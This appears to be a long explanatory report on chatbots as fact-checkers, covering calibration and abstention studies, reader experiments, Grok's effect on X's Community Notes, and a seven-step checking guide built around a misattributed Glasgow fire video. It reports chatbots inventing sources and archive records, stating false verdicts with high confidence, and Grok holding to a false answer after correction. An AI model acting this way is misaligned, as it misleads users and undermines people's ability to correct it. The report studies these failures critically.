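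The combined estimate was much better calibrated than stated confidence. On scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was 23.5 points with stated confidence and 12.9 with the estimate. On claims that require combining several facts, GPT-4o mini's error fell from 39.4 to 20.8 points. The remaining errors were still about as large as the made-up bot's. The method also needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. They can, however, ask a bot to argue both sides and see whether its facts change.

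### Whether models act on their doubt

A model could state its uncertainty accurately and still answer every question. Two research groups reached apparently conflicting results on whether models act on their confidence.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 63.7% right. When allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right. Both its stated confidence and its recalibrated internal probabilities helped to predict when it would abstain, but stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it was running. It abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% when they pushed its activity strongly towards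 the pattern of low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence, so confidence was a cause of its refusals.

Still, GPT-4o's refusals did little to separate its wrong answers from its right ones. Assuming it would otherwise have repeated its first answers, about 60% of the answers it withheld were right. It withheld 63% of its errors but kept only 47% of its right answers, which gives 0.10 on the scale where random refusals score 0. Refusing cut its coverage by more than half and raised its accuracy by 5.4 points.

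Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, with penalties of up to 100 times the reward for a right one. At the highest penalties, a model should answer only when it is almost certain. But the models almost never abstained, even when told to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

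The instructions probably explain much of the conflict. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. Given the same kind of option to abstain, Llama 3.1 70B did so only 4% of the time. When the researchers told models to abstain below a set level of confidence, the wording that had worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, but a paraphrase did affect it. Refusals therefore partly reflect the prompt and the model's tendencies, so the same refusal rate can mean different things in two bots.

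Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tried withholding any answer for which the model's stated confidence was below the λ/(1 + λ) threshold. On very hard exam questions with high penalties, this improved the results of all ten models. GPT-5 mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten averages stayed below zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. The models' confidence was far too high for the rule to work properly. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89%, with a calibration error of 50 points.

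### Fact-checking with an "uncertain" verdict

Some fact-checking systems can answer "uncertain" instead of ruling on a claim. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, built one on GPT-5.4 that searches the web and academic papers, runs code where a calculation can settle the claim, and then answers "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". On 95 claims, it answered "uncertain" six times and was right on 87 of the other 89 (97.8%).

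GPT-5.4 with ordinary web search answered all 95 claims and got 93 right (97.9%). The system that abstained also made two errors, so abstaining did not improve its accuracy by comparison. GPT-5.4 without any tools got 92 right, so the claims were probably too easy to show a benefit. Yang notes that five of the six withheld claims rested on web pages, news or forums instead of stronger sources. This suggests that the system abstained where evidence was weak, but it wasn't asked for a best guess, so nobody knows whether it would have been wrong.

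Letting models abstain also had little effect on their accuracy on medical claims. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, turned 1,000 exam-style questions into 3,996 statements for models to judge. GPT-5.5 was right on 88.9% of them when it had to choose true or false. When it could also answer "unknown", it did so on 2.1% of statements and was right on 89.7% of the rest. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 0.3%. Most of the statements were wrong answer options, so always answering "false" would have scored about 75%.

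GPT-5.5's stated confidence was moderately informative in that test. A randomly chosen correct verdict would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranjan and colleagues then used "unknown" answers to trigger further checks. The model first wrote out its reasoning and judged each statement against that reasoning. Where it answered "unknown", the system fetched definitions from a medical terminology database and judged the question's options again. This raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 92.0% to 96.2%. A public chatbot could similarly run another search when it is unsure, before showing the user a verdict.

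DeVerna and colleagues tested whether models choose the label "not enough information" when evidence is missing. In their experiment with PolitiFact summaries, they counted the label as correct only if the search program had failed to find the summary for that claim. Models usually chose it for fewer than 10% of claims. They often used it when the right summary was present and often failed to use it when the summary was absent. They used it nearly twice as often on "pants on fire" claims, for which the program missed more summaries.

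This test doesn't quite measure error, because a model may judge a claim correctly from memory or from a summary of a similar claim, which DeVerna and colleagues would have counted as a failure to abstain. The program also rarely missed the right summary, so there were few cases in which the model should have abstained.

Some older models abstained far more. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* tested five models without web search on 61,514 claims in 30 languages and allowed them to answer "no verdict". GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. That accuracy must exclude the claims without a verdict, since GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 57%. The accuracy figures in the table are interpreted the same way for all five models.

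| Model (tested by June 2025) | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 26% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34% | 30% | 37% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model on the claims it judged, but it abstained so often that it gave fewer right verdicts than GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was still the better choice if a wrong verdict did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one did good. Mixtral abstained nearly as often, yet was barely better than chance on the claims it judged, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is cautious. Public bots also seem to have mostly stopped refusing so often, as Grok declined to give a verdict on only about 2% of posts in early 2026.

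### The dispute over offering abstention

Lenz chose not to let its models abstain. In early trials, some models had refused to judge certain claims while others always gave a verdict. Lenz argued that one model's refusal can't be compared with another's confident mistake, and that a refusal is useless to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true. Models could still express doubt through their confidence scores.

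Yang makes the opposing case that a forced verdict hides weak or contradictory evidence. Lenz's own results support this, because three out of four of the confidence scores meant to show doubt were 9 or 10. "Can't tell" also helps the person asking if it stops them from sharing a ten-minute-old post.

Lenz's objection about comparing models is stronger, and tests of refusals to answer support it. Zong and colleagues asked three models about obscure facts from memory. Told to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%, so Llama's refusals could not have helped users tell which of its answers to doubt.

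The same researchers found an instruction that worked better. They told the model it would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and gain 0.4 for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only above 70% confidence. They also asked for a confidence score and gave the model a few principles, such as not assuming things without evidence. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, compared with 53% when it answered almost everything. It withheld 64% of its errors and kept 81% of its right answers, which scores 0.44 on the scale from random to perfect. Ranking GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and dropping the lowest did slightly better (0.48), but the new instruction did better on the other two models.

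This result conflicts with Wang, Zhou and colleagues' finding that models did not respond to announced penalties. Offering a reward for abstaining may matter more than threatening a penalty for errors, since abstaining earned nothing in their experiment. The two tests also used different questions and mostly different models.

Zong and colleagues measured the quality of the refusals by asking the model for its best guess after each one. This method addresses most of Lenz's objection. A tester can let every model abstain, then require a verdict from those that did, and compare all of them on the same claims. A public bot could similarly tell the user that it can't settle the claim, but also which way the evidence leans.

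### Other ways to show doubt

A confidence number is the simplest alternative to a refusal, but users can't rely on it alone. The same number corresponds to different error rates in different models, and a model that is well calibrated on familiar claims may not be on new kinds. A company could correct the numbers by comparing its bot's past verdicts with later fact-checks. It would need to repeat this for each new model and use claims like the ones people ask about. Fact-checkers mostly check false claims, so a correction based on those could fail on a more even mix of true and false ones.

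A bot can instead explain why it is unsure. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's explanations help people spot wrong answers. They asked 19 students to judge answers to competition maths problems. The explanations didn't help: the students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. For factual questions, the researchers used other models in place of human readers. Rewording an explanation to match the answering model's confidence didn't reliably help these readers catch errors, but adding information from an outside fact-check did.

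A useful reason for doubt would therefore name something the reader can check, such as "the hospital has not published this year's figures" for the post about the maternity ward. "This is probably accurate" only restates the bot's confidence. But a bot can also invent a reason, as ChatGPT invented an archive record for the photographs of sleeping troops.

Showing several models' verdicts side by side avoids relying on any one model's report of its own confidence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how models and people sort texts into categories. The models disagreed with each other much more on texts that also divided the human coders. The texts were not fact-checks, but if the pattern holds for viral claims, a split among chatbots would warn readers that professionals might split too, which is part of what a good signal of doubt should do.

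Agreement between models is less useful as a sign that a verdict is right, because models can make the same mistake, as Grok and Perplexity did over the Chinese cargo planes. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would also have left 63% of Lenz's claims unresolved, while ignoring differences of one step would have left 23% unresolved.

The most informative format might be a forecast of how a panel of fact-checkers would vote, such as "four out of five would call this false", because it makes clear what the bot is confident about. Professionals hired to check posts on X matched each other only about 60% of the time, and even a perfect checker would probably match any one of them less than 80% of the time. A bot that states 95% confidence on most posts is therefore overestimating how often a given fact-checker would agree, though it may be right about the facts. A forecast also suits claims where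 the dispute is over wording, such as how many countries count as "most states".

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) sets out how to score such forecasts. If a share p of fact-checkers would call a claim true, the variance, p(1 − p), measures how divided they are, from 0 when they all agree to 0.25 for an even split. One score measures how closely the model's predicted variance tracks the real variance across claims. But a forecast that 20% would say "true" has the same variance, 0.16, as a real vote of 80%, so this score would miss the error. A second score therefore compares the predicted and real shares directly.

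Applying this to viral claims would take a lot of fact-checking. A panel of three can split in only a few ways, and the three professionals Allen and colleagues hired were unanimous on about half of their articles. If 60% of all fact-checkers would call a claim true, the share on a panel of five would typically differ from 60% by about 22 percentage points. A tester could therefore judge the forecasts only on average, over hundreds of claims. If five fact-checkers each spent half an hour on each of 300 claims, the work would take 750 hours.

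## What a chatbot's verdict does to readers and to other fact-checking

People who read a chatbot's verdict tend to shift their views towards it, whether it is right or wrong. In recent experiments, bots with web search made people's judgements more accurate, while an early version of ChatGPT that was unsure about most true headlines did not help. On X, few people besides the person who asked see a chatbot's reply. Activity in Community Notes fell after X let users tag Grok, but it isn't clear that Grok caused the fall.

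### Two experiments with opposite results

Renault and colleagues preregistered a survey experiment with 1,592 US participants, committing to a plan before they collected data. Chatbot fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Those studies used different claims and participants, so the comparison is approximate.

An older experiment found no benefit. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines. A second also saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check under each headline, a third could click to reveal it, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by a person. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest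 said whether they would share it. The main measure was discernment, the proportion of true headlines a person believes minus the proportion of false ones.

ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but people who saw its fact-checks scored 4.5 points lower on discernment between true and false headlines than people who saw none, a difference within the margin of error. Human fact-checks improved discernment by 18 points.

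ChatGPT did much worse on the true headlines. It confirmed three of the 20, called four false and was unsure about 13. The human fact-checks had helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and had hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT could rarely do the same because it confirmed so few true headlines. Belief in the four it called false fell by 12.8 points.

This was not a clean comparison of people and machines. One of the researchers wrote the human fact-checks, which always gave the right verdict in their first sentence. The group that saw them also joined the study a year after the others. The 18-point gain therefore shows how much clear, accurate fact-checks can help, whoever writes them.

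### How far accuracy explains the difference

A newer experiment measured how much each kind of verdict changes people's trust in a headline. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, then question a chatbot about each headline and rate it again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 with live web search and began every answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". It was right on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the version of the chatbot and the kind of headline.

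| Average change in trust (first experiment / second experiment) | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Bot gave the right verdict | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| Bot gave the wrong verdict | −0.96 / −1.02 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| Bot answered "Unverifiable" | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered readers' trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Based on the first experiment's figures, a bot that correctly judged 73% of true headlines and misjudged the rest would raise trust in them by 0.42 points on average, less than half the increase a perfect bot would produce.

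These figures partly explain why the early ChatGPT did not help. If its mix of verdicts had moved people as much as the newer bot's did, the gap in trust between true and false headlines would have widened by 0.29 points using the first experiment's figures and 0.91 using the second's. A bot that was right 90% of the time and wrong the other 10% would have widened it by 1.40 and 1.62 points respectively. ChatGPT's poor verdicts alone could therefore have removed between two-fifths and four-fifths of the benefit.

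Other differences probably account for the rest. He and colleagues point out that ChatGPT 3.5 could not search the web, that the older study's headlines varied widely in age, and that its participants read fixed text instead of talking to a bot. The newer design may also exaggerate the effect. Its participants rated the same headline before and after the bot's verdict, so they could easily guess how the researchers expected their ratings to change.

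Chatbots can also mislead people when someone instructs them to. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers told the bot to argue either for or against the theory, and both kinds of bot changed beliefs substantially. Telling the bot to use only accurate information greatly reduced the harm, and a later correction reversed it. Because these bots were told to persuade, the results don't show what Grok ordinarily does.

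### How readers take an unsure verdict

A chatbot's "can't tell" affects how readers respond to a headline. In the older experiment, belief in the false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9.1 points, and willingness to share them by 9.8. This finding is fragile because it rests on only two headlines. In the newer experiment, "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines both times.

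The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began with phrases such as "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support, while "Unverifiable" at the start of an answer sounds more like a warning. Nobody has compared the two wordings directly. A warning can also reduce trust in true posts, and about half of the posts people question on X seem to be true. In the first of the newer experiments, labeling true headlines "Unverifiable" reduced trust in them about two-thirds as much as calling them false did.

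The two experiments lead to different conclusions about whether a bot should ever decline to rule. Based on the first experiment's figures, either "True" or "False" would always improve readers' trust more on average than "Unverifiable", however uncertain the bot was. Based on the second's, "Unverifiable" would be the best answer whenever the chance that the claim was true lay between about 14% and 51%. The results differ because the effect on true headlines changed direction between the experiments. A company that wants its bot to express doubt would have to test the exact wording on readers, using both true and false claims.

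### Party and the name of the bot

Renault and colleagues found that reactions to Grok's fact-checks split by party when participants knew Grok had written them, but reactions to Perplexity's did not. X always shows the bot's name, so the split is the more realistic result. It also fits usage, since Republicans are more likely to ask Grok and Democrats to ask Perplexity.

A bot's political slant seems to matter less than this suggests. He and colleagues built a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot, each limited to news outlets on its own side and told to express that side's principles. Participants mostly recognised the slant, and when they could choose, 89% of liberals took the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one. Both bots still moved nearly everyone's trust in the correct direction. The slant made a difference mainly when a true headline was also far from the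 participant's politics. Partisans may be reacting to Grok's brand more than to its answers, since Grok is tied to Elon Musk and the study's bots had no public reputation.

Studies that compare AI with human fact-checkers differ on whether the political left or right responds more to AI. *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) reported two experiments with 370 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a fact-check as AI rather than human made false news less believable, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both labels and relied more on the reputation of the news source. USAPP (2025), a London School of Economics blog on US politics, described an experiment with simulated social media posts. The article's headline suggested that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement.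 Believing a post and engaging with it are different outcomes, which may explain part of the conflict. The first study also used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had used a chatbot like today's.

### Trust in AI and human checkers

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, tested why earlier comparisons of trust had given inconsistent results. They showed 291 US adults headlines in simulated social media posts and told them that either an AI system or a human had checked the posts. A "false" label came with an explanation that cited contradicting evidence, an explanation that pointed to suspicious wording, or no explanation.

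Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers equally on average. Those who thought of machines as objective and precise trusted the AI more, and those who thought machines lack human judgement trusted it less, so the two beliefs offset each other. Participants were more likely to think of the AI's lack of judgement when it explained its verdict by citing evidence, although they understood that explanation better than the one about wording. They also preferred some explanation to none.

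The study had roughly 145 people per checker and would probably have missed a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation, so "equally" means that any gap is not large. Three larger experiments, with 3,978 participants, point the same way. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports that fact-checks still improved people's ability to tell true from false when a label disclosed that AI had helped.

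Trusting AI and human fact-checkers equally is a problem if they are not equally accurate, because readers would accept the AI's mistakes as readily as a human's.

### Who sees a reply

In these experiments, researchers showed everyone a verdict, but on X someone has to ask for one. The closest match is the group in the older experiment that could click to reveal ChatGPT's answer. About half of that group opened most of the fact-checks, and the other half opened only a few. When ChatGPT had correctly rejected a false headline, people who opened the fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left it closed.

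They probably did not cause this. People chose which fact-checks to open, and DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation. Across the whole group, discernment did not change. Some people who tag Grok may also be looking for support, so experiments may overstate how much its replies change the minds of those who ask.

Most other readers never see the reply. Bobek and colleagues suggest that the median reply had only 44 views because most replies sit inside existing threads. A displayed Community Note appears under the post, where everyone who sees the post can read it.

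Wack and Warren's data allow a rough comparison of the reach of notes and Grok's answers. Across the whole sample, Grok gave about 31 answers for every questioned post that displayed a note. At the median of 44 views each, those answers would total about 1,400 views, fewer than a single note gets on a moderately popular post. The true total is higher because a few replies draw large audiences, which raises the average above the median. People can also spread an answer further by sharing a screenshot, as happened with ChatGPT's false account of the sleeping troops.

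Community Notes reduce the reach of misleading posts and lead some authors to delete them, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). In Twitter's own survey, helpful notes made people about 26% less likely to agree with the post. However, notes may come too late to stop most of the spread.

### Where Community Notes are slow

Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample displayed a note. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and about 83% appeared within a day.

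Most of the delay comes after volunteers write a note, while it waits for enough ratings from people who usually disagree. Among posts that received any note, 45.5% had one before anyone asked Grok, and the median first note came half an hour after the first question. Bobek and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025, when the median first note came 10 hours after the post and the median first helpful note came after 21 hours.

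Popular posts attract many notes, but X displays few of them. Posts with at least one note, displayed or not, made up 15.6% of Wack and Warren's sample and received 33.6% of its likes. Posts with a displayed note received only 5.3% of the likes. Supplying notes faster would therefore help little without more raters or a quicker way for them to reach agreement.

### Replacement or complement

In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

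The weakness of this method is that it attributes every change that spring to Grok. The three months before the launch included the change of US president, when interest in political posts was probably unusually high, so some decline might have come anyway. Three months is also a short period for projecting a trend. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes, but they don't claim that Grok caused it. They speculate that chatbots may replace notes more than complement them.

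Bobek and colleagues call Grok and notes complementary. Only 4.9% of the posts that users asked Grok about had received a note, and the number of questions a post drew did not predict whether it would get a helpful one. But one would also expect a small overlap if Grok were replacing notes, because people who got their answer from Grok would no longer request or write a note. Their data start on the day users could first tag Grok, so they can't show how many notes these posts would have received before then.

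Since September 2025, the number of notes has been a poor measure of volunteer activity because X now lets AI programs write them. These programs helped increase displays of *Community Notes* by 86%, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), and most of the AI-written notes that earned display were on posts for which no human had proposed one. If AI writers account for all of that growth, they write about 46% of displayed notes, close to the half that Indicator reported for eight bots. Zhou and Hou's study period ended before these programs arrived, so the programs can't explain the early decline, though they could hide a later one.

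In February 2026, X also introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts when a user requests a note and volunteers then improve, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "Helpful" status, compared with 9.0% of notes written by humans and 14.1% of those written by AI. Collaborative notes drew a median of five raters, while human notes drew 23. Every kind of note still needs human raters, so the fall in ratings that Zhou and Hou found matters more than the fall in notes written.

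X has unintentionally created a way to test whether Grok is replacing human notes. At busy times, Grok answers only paying subscribers who tag it. If it is replacing notes, users without a subscription should request and write more of them then, while subscribers' behaviour should change less. Comparing the two groups at the same hours would remove the effect of breaking news, which makes everyone busier. Only X can easily run this test, because outsiders can't readily match volunteers' aliases to their accounts. X could also switch off Grok's replies for a random set of posts and count the human notes and ratings that follow.

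The effect of chatbots on fact-checking is best measured by how many people see an accurate correction, and how soon. X displays fewer than one in ten Community Notes, so losing some of them might not affect readers. But losing raters would delay or prevent notes that would otherwise appear. It could also make Grok worse, since Grok sometimes relies on notes, as it did with the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport. Notes often rely on professional fact-checkers, so a chatbot that drew people away from both would lose some of its own evidence.

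## How to check a viral claim with a chatbot

A chatbot can help find evidence about a doubtful post, but the judgment should rest on that evidence, not on the chatbot's verdict. The full procedure below takes several minutes, too long to use on every post. One way to choose which posts to check is Mike Caulfield's rule of investigating everything he shares and everything that provokes a strong reaction in him. Caulfield, who teaches people to check online claims, stood by the rule in an interview with AACE, an association for computing in education.

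### Seven steps

1. Decide whether the doubt concerns a statement, a quotation or a picture. A statement needs a record or a study, a quotation needs a recording or full transcript, and a picture needs its earliest copy. One post can need several of these. Caulfield (2026), in *New AI Information Literacy Videos Released (starring, in part, me)*, uses a post about scientists who walked through a ward in 1922 injecting comatose children with insulin, so that the first ones woke before the last had their injection. The story exaggerated a real breakthrough, and the photograph with it showed something else.

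2. Give the chatbot a screenshot of the whole post, and upload the picture or video file if there is one. A model that receives only a link may never see the picture. Caulfield tried different approaches on more than 1,000 items and got the best results when he added the whole post and asked nothing at first. A specific question tends to limit the answer to problems the user already suspects. His own doubt about the insulin post was whether the children woke so fast, but the answer also told him that the photograph was unrelated. This is one teacher's experience, not a controlled comparison.

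3. Then ask a neutral question that gives the date and place as the post's claim, such as "The post says this is Tel Aviv on 8 March 2026. What is the evidence for and against that?" The chatbot can then look for reports of that event, and the wording doesn't invite it to agree. Caulfield calls questions like this "sorting prompts". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, describes one about a photograph said to show the wartime pilot Shirley Slade. Google's AI Mode usually handled the picture correctly but sometimes repeated misinformation it had found online. Asked for the evidence on both sides, it began without taking a position and ended by concluding that the photograph was fake.

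4. Ask for named sources with links, and open them. Some will not exist. When Grok wrongly told users that MSNBC's protest footage came from 2017, it referred to "multiple fact-checks", and there were none, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI*. Real links often lead to a page about the source. Caulfield, in *SIFT for AI*, had a class check whether a study showed that chocolate improves memory. The chatbot linked to a news site, which linked to the study, and the study's highlights mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate.

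5. Search for a published fact-check without the chatbot. For a picture, also run a reverse image search, using a few still frames if it is a video. A fact-check sets out its reasoning, so a reader can see whether it concerns the same picture. The image search should end with the matching pictures themselves, because search tools now write summaries too. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* reports that Google's AI overviews accepted fake pictures of a real train attack in England in 2025.

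6. Put the same question to a second company's chatbot, and treat a split as a sign to wait. Grok called one of the fake Huntingdon images a genuine photo, while ChatGPT called it AI-generated. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models often make the same mistakes. A single bot can also split with itself. Grok gave three conflicting accounts of one video of an attack on an Iranian school, as Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, found.

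7. If the news is still breaking, ask again later in a new chat, and request the latest information with links. Early on, a search may find little that is reliable. Alyukov (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found in a small study that when chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sites, the cause could be a lack of credible information on the subject. The study found little evidence that Russian actors had manipulated the models.

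Arguing with the bot is a poor substitute for the last step. In March 2026, Grok told users that real footage of burning drainage canals in Tehran came from a 2017 wildfire in California. It kept to that answer even after users sent it footage of the 2017 fire to compare and X's head of product told it to follow a Community Note, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*.

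### The Glasgow fire video

A fire broke out in a shop next to Glasgow Central Station on Sunday 8 March 2026. DW reported that the fire service got the call at 3.46pm. EBU Spotlight's *False claims of assassinations and fires* records that by late that night a video of the fire was circulating with the caption "Firefighting efforts continue in Tel Aviv, aglow from Iranian missiles". The war with Iran was then in its second week, and people were looking for signs of damage in Israel.

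When a user on X asked Grok what it thought of the video, Grok replied that it showed a Tel Aviv building and matched reports of falling missile debris. Grok later described the video as a 2024 residential fire in Tel Aviv. Full Fact put its own question to several models through their APIs and got three wrong answers. Grok also repeatedly told another user that a genuine photograph of the Glasgow fire was AI-generated.

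| Wrong answer | Step that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| Grok: an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv | 4, since reports of missile strikes would not contain this clip |
| Grok, in a later reply on X: a 2024 residential fire in Tel Aviv | 4, by asking for a copy of the video from 2024 |
| ChatGPT: a fire on Corkidi Street, Tel Aviv, first posted by the Israeli outlet N12 on 26 October 2024 | 4 or 5, but only by comparing the two videos |
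| Gemini 2.5 Pro: old footage from October 2024 | 4, by asking for a copy from that month |
| Grok, about a photograph: AI-generated | 5, by finding other pictures of the same scene |

The first three steps would have helped less. The user's question to Grok was already open and neutral, and Grok still repeated the caption. Uploading the video without the caption might have removed the hint about Tel Aviv, but chatbots often get a picture's location wrong even without a hint.

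ChatGPT's answer was the hardest to catch because the fire it described was real. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Fire At Tel Aviv Munitions Storage Building*, investigated a different video, filmed from a balcony. It first appeared on 26 October 2024, the day of a fire in a residential building on Corkidi Street. On 28 February 2026, eight days before the Glasgow fire, X users reposted it as evidence that Tel Aviv was burning. ChatGPT apparently attributed that video's history to the Glasgow one. A user who looked up the street and the date would have found a news report and a genuine fact-check that seemed to confirm the answer, and would have had to watch both videos to see that they were different.

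A reverse image search had the best chance of finding the true origin. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) explains that staff matched the clip to a Vyro Media video that the BBC had also used. They checked the photograph by locating the street and comparing details with other images from the scene. In the first hours, a search tool might not yet have indexed any copy from Glasgow, so a user who found nothing should have waited.

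Asking a second chatbot helped only with some pairs. Grok's API answer conflicted with both ChatGPT's and Gemini's, so two of the three pairs would have disagreed. ChatGPT and Gemini both dated the video to October 2024, so a user who asked only those two would have seen false confirmation. Asking Grok again on X could have made this worse, since its second answer was closer to ChatGPT's than its first. Waiting for a fact-check worked better. Full Fact published its article on 9 March, and the Glasgow video is not among the errors Full Fact recorded when it asked the models again.

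ChatGPT and Gemini both correctly implied that the video did not show an Iranian attack that week, so a user deciding whether to share the post would have made the right choice. But a user who replied that the fire happened in 2024 would have spread a new false claim. It is safer to repeat only the part of an answer that the sources confirm, in this case that the caption was wrong.

### When a chatbot's verdict is enough

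A chatbot's verdict is enough when the claim is settled, the answer links to sources that support it, and a mistake would do little harm. The insulin post is a good example, because historians have long known how the first patients received insulin, and a reader who got it wrong would only believe an exaggerated story. Even there, one source needed a further check, because the answer credited the photograph to Library and Archives Canada but linked to ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers.

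Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates fact-checking at the European Digital Media Observatory, similarly says in DW's *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025) that chatbots can be useful for very simple checks but that users should always compare the answer with other sources. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told DW that people should not regard chatbots as fact-checking tools at all, because it is unclear how consistently they perform, especially on unusual cases. Models have improved since both spoke in May 2025, but Simon's point about consistency still holds for pictures, as the Glasgow answers from 2026 show.

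A chatbot's verdict alone is not enough when it could lead someone to act against another person. In August 2025, Grok misidentified an AFP photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza City, as a picture of a Yemeni child from 2018. RTÉ reported that people publicly accused a French lawmaker who had shared the photograph of spreading disinformation. Comparing the picture with AFP's own copy would have shown that Grok was wrong.

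The same caution applies to medical doses, voting rules and anything that might make someone flee or stay put. For these, the user should go to the responsible body, such as a health service or election office, and use the chatbot at most to find its page. When sources are missing or conflict, the user can choose not to share the post.

### What journalists and moderators should do differently

A journalist's mistake reaches many more people than a private user's, so a chatbot's answer should never be the evidence for a published verdict. It can suggest places, dates and search terms, which the journalist then confirms with a person or an original record. For the Glasgow fire, the Scottish Fire and Rescue Service's *Large building fire on Union Street, Glasgow* confirms that the event happened, but not that a particular clip shows it, so the journalist has to match the footage separately.

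Journalists can also check a chatbot's answer with an expert. PolitiFact reporters ask experts whether anyone they respect might disagree with them. A chatbot can list possible objections, but a named expert can explain which ones matter and be held accountable for that judgement.

Moderators who rely on a chatbot also risk labelling or removing accurate posts. Grok, for example, rejected genuine pictures from Glasgow, Tehran and Gaza. It is safer to treat the bot's verdict as a reason for a person to check the post, and to act only on a source that person has opened.

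Users' requests to chatbots are useful to both groups, whatever the bots answer. Indicator's tracker uses them to find posts that may contain misinformation or news. It lists the posts with the most English-language requests to Grok and shows the number of requests for each, a typical Grok reply, and whether volunteers have proposed or attached a Community Note. Mantzarlis reports that the listed posts can also expose patterns of deception by influential accounts, including one that subverted the rating of notes.

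Tags are useful early on because users typically question a post hours before X displays a note on it. But they are a weak guide to whether the post is false, because about half of all questioned posts seem to be true. A fact-checker should therefore use the number of tags to decide which posts to check, then check each one from scratch.

Tags also miss a lot. The fake airport video that DFRLab studied drew 353 tags and more than 6.8 million views, or about one tag per 19,000 views. At that rate, a false post with 100,000 views would draw only about five tags and would not stand out. The tracker leaves out requests in other languages, and anyone can inflate a count by organising others to tag the bot. Fact-checkers who work on smaller communities or in other languages would still need reader tips and their own searches.

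The tags are most valuable where other checks are scarce. In Wack and Warren's sample, 21.7% of posts about health and medicine had received a Community Note, whether or not it was displayed, compared with 11.1% of posts about the economy and business and 11.3% of posts about sports. A newsroom could sort questioned posts by reach and check those with no note or existing fact-check. Grok judged 57.7% of the economic posts to be true, so many of these checks would probably confirm the claim.

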